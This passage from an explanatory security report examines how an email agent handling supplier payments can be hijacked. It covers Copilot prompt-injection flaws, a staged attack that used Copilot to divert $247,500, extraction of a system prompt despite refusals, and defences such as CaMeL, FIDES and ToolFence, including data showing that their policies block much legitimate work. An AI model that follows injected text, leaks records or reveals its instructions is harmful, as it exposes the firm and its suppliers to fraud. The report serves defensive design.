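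Replies of this kind would weaken the search for quoted threads, which works best when it never finds a thread that an outsider invented. If outsiders could get a usable reply from the agent in half of their attempts and quote it instead of an invented thread, the probability that the search succeeds in a fraud would rise from 19% to 59%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from about 5.2 to 1.7.

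The agent could avoid some of this by replying only that Marlow has received the message. Its internal notes are harder to fix, because a summary that never repeated outsiders' claims would be useless. The notes need to preserve provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from and who could write or change it.

### Stealing records without an account

An attacker usually needs a password or a stolen session to read someone's mailbox. Several flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot removed that requirement by making the assistant do the reading:

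| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What he could take | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025 | To send an email | Emails, spreadsheets and chats | Fixed |
| Copirate 365 | A victim who used Copilot with a document the attacker had shared | Emails and other data open to the victim | Fixed on March 5, 2026 |
| SearchLeak | A victim who clicked a link | Emails, calendar entries and company files | Fixed by June 2026 |

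Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and The Decoder says a complete fix took five months. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Varonis, the company that tested Pinchy, discovered the SearchLeak flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. Its researcher Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the flaw combined three weaknesses: Copilot treated text in a link as an instruction, a safety filter acted too late, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, could pass the stolen text to the attacker's server. The attack needed all three. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so a warning to avoid strange websites wouldn't have helped the victim.

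Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, so the attacker could reach whatever the victim could. In Taler's example, the attacker took only the title of an email, but a title may contain a login code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these codes often stay valid for several minutes, which is long enough for a script to take over an account. A flaw that only lets an attacker read data could therefore let him send email from someone else's mailbox. If the mailbox belonged to Ana Reyes, his messages would have her four years of history behind them.

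Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Varonis presented a proof of concept and reported no real attacks. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw its official identifier on June 4, 2026, and that customers didn't have to do anything because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

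More flaws of this kind may turn up, but a company can reduce the loss by limiting what each user's assistant can search. If the payables manager's account can open every supplier's bank details and the whole approval matrix, one careless click could put both at risk.

### A hijacked account with an assistant

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (August 2026) describes a simulation in which the company's security testers, who already had access to an employee's account, used Copilot to steal a payment.

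Copilot helped the testers hide login warnings from the employee, work out the company's hierarchy and identify the chief executive as a target. They then had it draft an email to him in the employee's style, based on a conversation the two were already having. The chief executive clicked the link in the email, and the testers captured his login session, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication.

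Using the chief executive's account, the testers asked Copilot to summarize recent financial messages. Copilot found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. The testers then had it write to the finance team as the chief executive, asking them to change the bank details for that payment. The finance team changed the details and sent the money. A forwarding rule diverted the team's replies, so the chief executive never saw them.

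Copilot did what it normally does for the person logged in, so there was no software flaw to fix. The payment process was weak because the finance team did not call the payee before accepting a bank change emailed by its own chief executive.

Barracuda, which sells email security, staged this attack and doesn't report how often any step would work against unsuspecting staff. The attack is still useful evidence of what an ordinary mailbox contains. In *Your email knows where your money is*, Chadha quotes Daniel Avulov of Barracuda as saying that attackers can read a company's structure from organization charts or deduce it from messages. If he is right, restricting access to the charts does little good once an attacker can search the mail.

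### Does the assistant give the attacker anything new?

Barracuda concludes that the main risk is speed and scale, because the assistant gave the testers no new privileges. A patient criminal could have read the same emails, worked out who reported to whom and found the same transfer.

Shah and colleagues found that many attackers stay in a hijacked account long enough to read its mailbox. But attackers may not find this worth the effort, since few of the attacks that Ho and colleagues studied used targeted messages.

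In an invented example, an attacker has 40 hijacked mailboxes and takes three hours to find a promising payment in each by hand, so he can search about 13 in a 40-hour week. If an assistant cuts this to five minutes per mailbox, he can search all 40 in a little over three hours, and mailboxes that were not worth reading become profitable. If more frauds then came from genuine accounts, a sender's long history would be weaker evidence for Marlow, even if fraud overall became no more common.

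Speed may also help the attacker avoid detection. According to Barracuda, he is most likely to lose access at the beginning, when one login warning could expose him. Barracuda also says that asking Copilot avoids the suspicious searches and bulk downloads that security teams might notice.

The claim about privileges is also true only in some settings. In Barracuda's simulation, the attacker and the assistant had the same permissions. In SearchLeak and EchoLeak, the attacker had no account at the company, so the assistant gave him access he couldn't have had otherwise. Lazzaro also reports that Bargury got Copilot to reveal information that the logged-in user wasn't allowed to see.

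Barracuda's conclusion doesn't apply to an email agent like Marlow's for a simpler reason. The agent answers strangers who lack its permissions. If a fraudster persuades it to send him a list of unpaid invoices, he gains access as well as time, because he could not have opened the list himself. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, involving confidential information instead of the billing file.

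### What refusals and questions reveal

An agent can refuse a request correctly and still help the person who made it. Each reply below would be natural in a payables mailbox, but a fraudster could use it to plan his next attempt:

| Marlow's agent replies | What a fraudster learns |
|---|---|
| "We don't have this address on file for Tarn" | He needs a different mailbox |
| "Only Tarn's finance office can change bank details" | Whom to impersonate |
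| "Invoices above $10,000 need the finance director's approval" | To bill $9,900, or to pose as the director |
| "We will phone the number we have for you" | To change the phone number first and wait |

Even an agent that only says yes or no can reveal a limit. Suppose it tells suppliers whether an invoice needs a director's approval, and a fraudster guesses that the limit is a whole number of thousands between $1,000 and $128,000. He could find the limit with seven invoices by halving the remaining range each time. Response times could also hint at the limit if small invoices go through in an hour and large ones wait until the next day.

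Researchers have done little to measure this risk directly in email agents, but they probe assistants in much the same way. The researcher behind Embrace The Red asked Copilot to list its tools, and it refused. When he asked for the same information in a different form, Copilot gave him the list, which included the tool that writes to memory. According to Willison, Bargury similarly obtained Copilot's system prompt, although the prompt told Copilot not to discuss its instructions. If Marlow puts its approval limits in the agent's prompt, it should assume that a persistent outsider may be able to extract them.

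Marlow could send everyone the same short reply, saying that it has received the request and will contact the supplier through details already on file. This reveals that Marlow makes call-backs, but a fraudster who knows this still has to answer Tarn's phone, unless someone has let him replace the number on file. A rule that flags only recent changes of phone number is riskier to reveal, because it depends on fraudsters not knowing about it.

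Honest suppliers need to know why Marlow hasn't paid them, and a vague reply doesn't tell them. The agent could leave the explanation to the clerk who phones Tarn, since the clerk would be speaking to the real supplier.

Some of this information is public anyway. Florida Tech, Royal Roads University and New West End Company all publish rules about who may approve what. An organization that publishes its rules needs controls that work even when attackers have read them.

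### Which records are most exposed

The four records differ in who can write to them and in what a thief would gain. No study has compared them on both counts, so the following order is a judgment from the cases above and from how companies normally keep each record. A rank of 1 means most exposed:

| Record | Who can write to it | Corruption | What a thief would learn | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
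| Mail history | Anyone who can send an email | 1 | Pending payments, relationships, writing styles, login codes and often copies of the other records | 1 |
| Vendor master file | Payables staff, and any agent that can edit it | 2 | Suppliers' bank accounts, tax numbers, contacts and payment terms | 2 |
| Organization chart | Personnel staff, and perhaps managers | 3 | Names, posts and reporting lines | 4 |
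| Delegation-of-authority record | A few senior people | 4 | Limits, approvers and which payments need a second signature | 3 |

Mail history is the record most exposed to both corruption and theft. It is also the hardest record for an email agent to do without, because the agent has to read the mailbox to do its job. Marlow can still stop the agent from treating old mail as a source for bank details and limit how much of the archive the agent searches for each request.

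The order for corruption reflects how easily someone could make a false entry, not how much harm it would do. A stranger can put a false account number in Marlow's mail, but no money moves until somebody acts on it. The same number in the vendor file could redirect every later payment meant for Tarn. The delegation record is the hardest of the four to change, but a false limit there could make many unauthorized payments look proper.

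For theft, the delegation record ranks above the organizational chart, the reverse of their order for corruption. A thief can often reconstruct the chart from mail or public profiles, but unless the company publishes the delegation record, it may be the only place to find the exact payment size that triggers a second person's review.

These ranks apply to the original records. If the agent copies Tarn's contact details from an email into its own memory, the copy is as easy to corrupt as the mailbox, even if the agent later calls it "Tarn's details on file".

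## Ways to give an agent context it can rely on

Marlow's agent needs some of these records to do its job, but it doesn't have to receive them as text. It could query a program about them, or a separate program could consult them before any payment goes out. The choice affects what happens to the Tarn request even when the records are the same.

### Records in the prompt

In the simplest design, the model reads the records beside the email:

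1. Software finds Tarn's entry in the vendor file, Marlow's approval limits and Reyes's earlier messages.
2. It puts them in the model's prompt with the new email.
3. The model sees that the account numbers differ and decides what to do.
4. If it decides to go ahead, it edits Tarn's bank details and queues the $48,000.

A good model may well stop at the third step. It may also spot problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a contact number that changed three weeks earlier. But nothing checks the model's conclusion before the money is sent. The email can influence how the model interprets the records, whether it relies on them and what it does next. A line such as "your file still shows our closed account" might be enough to mislead it. An attacker who hijacks the agent can also make it copy anything in the prompt into a reply, including Tarn's tax number and Marlow's approval limits.

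### A lookup tool with narrow answers

In the second design, the model sees the email but not the records. It sends questions to a program, which reads the records and returns short answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this account on file for Tarn? | No |
| May Ana Reyes give payment instructions for Tarn? | No |
| Has anyone at Marlow confirmed this change by phone? | No |

These answers justify a hold and reveal little, though how much they reveal depends on the form of the question. Suppose Tarn's real account number has ten digits. If the tool reveals only whether a complete number matches, a hijacked agent might need up to ten billion guesses. That drops to 34 if the tool also reveals whether each guess is too high or too low. The answer about Reyes is easier to extract, because an attacker can try every name on Tarn's website. The program should also limit the agent to questions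 about the supplier whose invoice is under discussion, or the agent could work through the rest of the file.

A hostile email can't change the answers, but it can still influence whether the model requests them and what it does afterwards. The models in the SEA tests checked less than a third of the claims they could have checked. Marlow's agent could receive three negative answers and pay anyway, because it is still able to make payments.

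### A check outside the model

The third design takes that power away:

1. The model reads the email and proposes paying Tarn's $48,000 invoice into the new account.
2. A separate program receives the proposal as four fields: supplier, invoice, amount and account. It doesn't read the email.
3. The program consults the vendor file and the delegation record. It finds that the account isn't on file and that nobody has recorded a call-back.
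4. It blocks the payment and asks a clerk to phone Tarn's finance office.

An attacker can still influence the proposal and waste the clerk's time, but even a well-written story can't affect a program that never reads it. In the mailbox tests by Wu and colleagues, the defence that stopped all the attacks also used software to check a claim before the agent could act on it.

The check protects only the actions that pass through it. If it covers payments but not outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can still send a stranger the list of unpaid invoices. The check also depends on the vendor file, so it will approve a fraudster's account once somebody has added that account to the file.

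| Design | What a hostile email can influence | What a hijacked agent could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the prompt | The model's reading of the records, its decision and the payment | Every record in the prompt |
| Lookup tool | Which questions the model asks, its decision and the payment | The answers, one at a time |
| Outside check | The proposal and the clerk's workload | Whatever reasons the check gives for a refusal |

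These leaks are in addition to anything else the agent can open, such as its own mailbox. Marlow can combine the last two designs, using the lookup to help the agent write a sensible note to the clerk and the outside check to control payments.

### Labels that follow the data

The outside check can do more if each value has a provenance label, a tag that records where the value came from and stays with it as the agent copies or processes it. Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, use such labels to stop untrusted text from controlling important actions.

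*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. One model sees the request but not the email, and writes a short program with a step for each part of the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. CaMeL runs the program and records that the address came from an email. If the user doesn't already trust the address, CaMeL can ask for approval before sending the reminder.

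Separating the two models would not be enough without the labels, because whoever wrote the email couldn't add a step to the program but could still get the second model to extract the wrong address. The Tarn request has the same weakness, because paying Tarn's invoice is a legitimate step and only the account number is fraudulent.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write a rule against this for payments:

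call_send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted)

When the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be "tainted", meaning taken from an untrusted source or calculated using one. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any step runs. It can also require one step to come before another, so Marlow could demand a recorded call-back before any change to bank details. A plan without the call would fail the check before the agent changed Tarn's entry, and the model could then add the missing step.

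Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES can label data with everyone who might have written it and everyone who may read it. When an agent combines two sources, the result has all the possible writers of both, but only the readers who may see both. At Marlow this would give:

| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
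| Reyes's email | Anyone who can send email | Marlow and Tarn |
| Marlow's approval limits | A few senior people | Marlow |
| A note that draws on both | Both groups | Marlow |

The list of writers would prevent the agent's daily summary from presenting Reyes's claim as an internal fact, because the summary would keep the email's label. The list of readers would stop the agent from sending Tarn a reply that draws on the approval limits. It wouldn't prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching an agent's actions may infer information from them, as a fraudster could from Marlow's response times.

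### When the account number exists only in the email

The new account number in Reyes's message is labeled "anyone who can send email". Under the payment rule, the agent can't use it, however long Reyes has dealt with Marlow and however reasonable her explanation is. Any copy of the number in a summary or a memory keeps the label, so the agent can't use that either.

A looser rule would allow the fraud. In one example from Costa and colleagues, an isolated model returns only a yes or no on whether any recent email contains a meeting request. If one does, the agent creates a calendar entry with details taken from the email. This keeps instructions in the email from reaching the model that plans the work, and a false calendar entry does limited harm. If Marlow handled bank changes the same way, the isolated model would return "yes", and the agent would save the fraudster's number. For payments,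 Marlow needs the stricter FIDES policy, which requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision to act.

The strict rule also blocks the 99 genuine bank changes that Marlow would see for each fraudulent one. To let them through, Marlow needs a second source for the new account number. When Tarn's finance officer reads the number out over the phone, the clerk can enter it with the call as its source, and the agent may then use that entry even though the number in the email is still untrusted. If the clerk copies the number from the email instead, it will be wrongly labeled as coming from a Marlow employee, so the software should require a record of the call with every new account.

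The amount needs similar treatment. The $48,000 first appears on Tarn's invoice, which an outsider wrote, so the rule in CaMeLoT would block the payment, as it would for any supplier's bill. Marlow can avoid this by calculating the amount from its own purchase order and delivery record.

### Security and completed tasks

The main evidence on both systems comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Researchers add hostile instructions to the data the agent reads and count how often it carries them out. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an older model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The researchers didn't count actions that the policies allowed, so the zero means only that no attack broke the policies, not that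 no attack had any effect.

The policies also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Environment | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

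FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, and the gap doubled with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But it still lost almost half of the banking tasks. Many of these required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. Much of a payables agent's work is of this kind.

Estimates for CaMeL vary more. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite the original paper's figure of 67% of AgentDojo tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Two teams that ran CaMeL themselves found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (29.9%) and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Li, Cao and Xiao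 (2026), in *ToolFence*, also recorded no successful attacks. In their tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for an agent with no defence, and took almost 13 times as long on a subset of the tasks.

Both teams were promoting rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to fit its tests, so their figures may understate what CaMeL can do. In all the results, labels protected strongly against the attacks in AgentDojo. The reduction in completed work depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

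The attacks in AgentDojo are also fixed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with fixed attacks often overstate protection, though some defences that restrict an agent's actions still worked when the attacks adapted. Attacks worked much better when the user let the content determine what the agent should do, as an instruction like "Deal with today's mail" does.

CaMeL and FIDES start from a request by a trusted user, whereas Marlow's agent starts work when an outsider writes. Marlow could fill this gap by writing a fixed procedure for each of a few types of email, such as an invoice, a bank change or a request for a document, and having an isolated model sort each email into one of those types. FIDES already lets a model choose from a short list like this. The email would then influence which procedure runs, but not its steps.

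### Letting a model weigh the context

The main argument for letting a model judge requests is that fixed procedures can't anticipate everything people ask for. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Agent Access Control, in which a reasoning engine separate from the agent's main model considers who is asking, their history with the agent, the setting and the apparent purpose. The engine can then adjust the answer instead of simply allowing or refusing the request. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of the quarterly financial report. The manager gets detailed figures, while the analyst gets an overview without sensitive figures or client names.

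This would be useful in a payables mailbox. If Reyes asks why Marlow hasn't paid, the engine could give her the status of Tarn's invoice but leave out the approver's name. A yes-or-no rule might refuse to answer or reveal too much.

The proposal is a position paper with one worked example and no experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues say that the field still lacks suitable benchmarks and a language for writing such policies. A more basic objection is that an attacker can supply much of the evidence the engine would use. Someone who hijacks Reyes's mailbox gets her identity and her history, and can invent an innocent purpose. Putting the engine outside the main model doesn't solve this if both read the same misleading email.

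Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, limit what an LLM judge can decide alone. The company assigns each tool a risk score. The judge works out which tools a task needs, calculates the overall risk and estimates its own uncertainty. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a person decides. In their example, reading sales leads and posting a count on Slack scores 3 out of 10 for risk, and the judge approves it. Changing a firewall scores 9.5, above the threshold of 8, so the request goes to a security analyst.

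They haven't tested the design either, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use prompt injection to manipulate the judge. The uncertainty estimate seems especially weak against fraud, because a model misled by a convincing lie may still give its answer high confidence. The company's own risk scores are more useful. If Marlow gave every bank change a high score and an ordinary program applied the threshold, the request would go to a person regardless of the model's assessment of Reyes.

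### Checking each action against a request

Unlike Agent Access Control, ToolFence limits the agent to what an authenticated user has asked for. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and the allowed source of each important argument. For example, a recipient might have to match the request exactly, match a trusted company record, or come from a document that the user named.

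An ordinary program then compares every proposed action with the list of permissions. Outside content can supply a value if a permission allows it, but can't create a permission. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, an isolated model reviews the step and can add a narrow permission.

Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 64.3% of the ordinary tasks, only two percentage points fewer than it did without a defence. They also removed parts of the system in tests with Llama 3.3-70B, on a benchmark that includes false memories as well as injected text:

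| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| A model judges every action | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| ToolFence without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolFence without model review of missing permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The checks on arguments provided much of the security, which supports paying close attention to the account number. But the model judge did nearly as well as the full system, which is better evidence for model judges than either earlier proposal offers. The judge in this test compared each action with an authenticated request, though, and didn't decide whether a sender's history made the request trustworthy.

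ToolFence did much worse when attackers spread their influence over many steps, and 29.4% of those attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that a harmful action can start to look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may grant a permission that is too broad.

In another test, which raises the most serious objection for Marlow, ToolFence wrongly accepted five of 285 unauthorized actions. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The program could confirm that the number came from the user, but not that the user had good reason to believe it. If a clerk believes Reyes's message and tells the agent to pay Tarn at the new account, ToolFence could approve the payment for the same reason. An instruction to pay "the account shown on the invoice" would be just as dangerous, because the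 fraudster may have written the invoice. Marlow could close both gaps by requiring the account to match the vendor file, even when an employee asks for something else.

### An asymmetric rule for context

Marlow can use a model's judgment without letting the model approve payments. The model could use context such as a sender's history, writing style, job title and place on the organization chart to scrutinize a request more closely or send it to the right person. That context alone wouldn't be enough to authorize an action that is hard to reverse. A signed delegation or a confirmed entry in the vendor file is different, because someone entitled to give permission has already given it.

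Under this rule, an odd tone in Reyes's email can trigger a call, but a familiar tone can't cancel one. The rule has a cost, since Marlow will phone many suppliers who are telling the truth. The earlier assumptions show how much, if Marlow gets 100 bank-change requests a year, each affecting a $48,000 invoice:

| If Marlow skipped the call for familiar senders | All frauds come from outsiders | A fifth come from hijacked mailboxes |
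|---|---|---|
| Saved on calls each year | $1,340 | $1,340 |
| Expected loss to fraud each year | $960 | $9,900 |

The asymmetric rule costs Marlow about $380 a year more than trusting familiar senders in the first case and saves about $8,500 in the second. Marlow doesn't know which case it is in, so the extra $380 seems worth paying.

Several less obvious cases test the wording of the rule:

- **A new phone number.** A clerk can change a supplier's number back in seconds, so this looks easy to reverse. But a false number can turn the next call-back into a confirmation of fraud. The rule should therefore cover any record that later approvals depend on.
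- **Confidential information.** Marlow can't take back a customer list once the agent has sent it, so the rule has to cover disclosures as well as payments.
- **A fast lane.** If requests from familiar senders go to a queue that needs only one approver, context has in effect replaced the second approval. It may affect who handles a request and how soon, but not what evidence Marlow requires.
- **Deliberate false alarms.** An attacker could forge suspicious messages from Tarn to delay its money. Marlow should hold the change of account but keep paying the old one, and should combine repeated requests about the same supplier into a single call.

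The rule can also fail at the last step, when a person approves the action. If the approval screen shows "known contact for four years, thread matches", a busy clerk may accept that as enough. Li, Cao and Xiao note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The screen should therefore show whether someone has made the call and what Tarn said, and leave out the agent's opinion of the sender.

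### Standing permissions for routine work

An agent can't ask a person about everything. If a clerk has to approve every $40 courier bill and every copy of an invoice, Marlow might as well do without the agent.

The rule allows for this through standing permissions, which a person with the right authority grants in advance. For example, Marlow's finance director could let the agent:

- send a supplier copies of its own invoices, at an address already on file
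- pay invoices of up to $500 that match an order and a delivery, into the account on file
- pay no more than $10,000 a month in this way across all suppliers

The director has already approved this type of action, so the agent doesn't need to decide whether it trusts the sender. The monthly cap guards against a large bill split into many small ones. These payments can still go wrong, but the money would go to an established supplier, and Marlow could probably recover it.

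Tallam and Miller suggest something similar for CaMeL, with three risk levels. The agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. Wire transfers, outgoing emails and other irreversible or externally visible actions would need approval with multi-factor authentication. They don't test this on CaMeL, and the last level is too broad for a payables mailbox, since the agent would need approval to tell Reyes that her invoice had arrived. Marlow could put fixed acknowledgments in a lower level and keep the strictest one for payments, new recipients and confidential attachments.

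A standing permission can also become outdated or too generous. Marlow should give each one an expiry date, and only the people who can grant a permission should be able to widen it. If the agent could raise its own limit after 50 payments without a problem, an attacker could get a higher limit by sending small, harmless invoices.

### Access by channel and approval for new recipients

Marlow can also limit how much data a successful deception exposes. After its agent sent credentials and a customer export to strangers, Varonis proposed limiting the data an agent can search based on the channel that triggered the task. An email from outside would give the agent access to less data than one from a verified colleague, and an internal Slack message from the agent's user would have its own access level.

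At Marlow, software could set these limits before the model reads the message:

| What starts the task | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Email from an unknown address | The message only |
| Email from an address on file for Tarn | Tarn's own invoices and orders |
| Email from a verified colleague | Records that the colleague may see |
| A task from the payables manager inside the accounting system | Records needed for that task |

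Like the customer limits in Microsoft's Sales Order Agent, these limits would confine someone who hijacked Reyes's mailbox to Tarn's business, even if the hijacker fully controlled the model. They are weaker against an attacker inside Marlow. In Barracuda's simulation, the request to change bank details came from the chief executive's real account, which any system would probably class as a verified colleague. A trusted channel should therefore let the agent read more, but the sender's instructions should not count as approval.

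Varonis also proposes requiring a person's approval before the agent starts correspondence with an address it hasn't dealt with before. This would stop an injected instruction to forward files to a new address. It might not have stopped "Dan", though, because he wrote first and the agent only had to reply. Marlow should count an address as known only after an employee has approved it, even if the agent has already exchanged messages with it. Even then, the control wouldn't protect against a hijacked mailbox that Marlow has written to for years.

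Varonis also recommends human approval for credentials, financial requests and mail leaving the company. It says that changes to the system's design worked better in its tests than changes to the prompt, but it doesn't report how each proposal performed. The case for these proposals rests mainly on how they work. For example, limiting which data an agent can open also limits what it can send if it is hijacked.

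### Separate rights to read and to change

Permission to read a record should not include permission to change it. Marlow's agent needs to know whether an account is on file for Tarn, but it doesn't need to be able to replace that account. In Fleming and colleagues' design, each permission names both a tool and a type of use, such as reading or writing, and the judge has instructions to prefer read-only access.

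Applied to Marlow's records, the separation might look like this:

| Record | What the agent may read | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Mail archive | Messages relevant to the current request | Nothing already stored |
| Vendor master file | Narrow answers about the current supplier | Nothing, but it may propose a change |
| Organization chart | Whether a person holds a post | Nothing |
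| Delegation record | Nothing, because the outside check reads it | Nothing |
| Its own notes | Notes about the current supplier | New notes, with their source attached |

Removing write access prevents a hijacked agent from putting a false account into the vendor file, but it doesn't prevent the agent from leaking what it reads. Narrow answers and limits on recipients address that risk. Marlow needs both protections because an agent that can't edit the file could still help a fraudster write a more convincing request to someone who can.

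The agent can still save the clerk time on genuine changes. It can fill in a proposed update for Tarn, attach Reyes's email and find the contact number in the 2022 contract. The clerk then calls that number and enters the account number the finance officer reads out. Marlow should keep these proposals out of the vendor file and somewhere the payment program can't read them. Otherwise, the program could send money to a proposed account before anyone has approved it.
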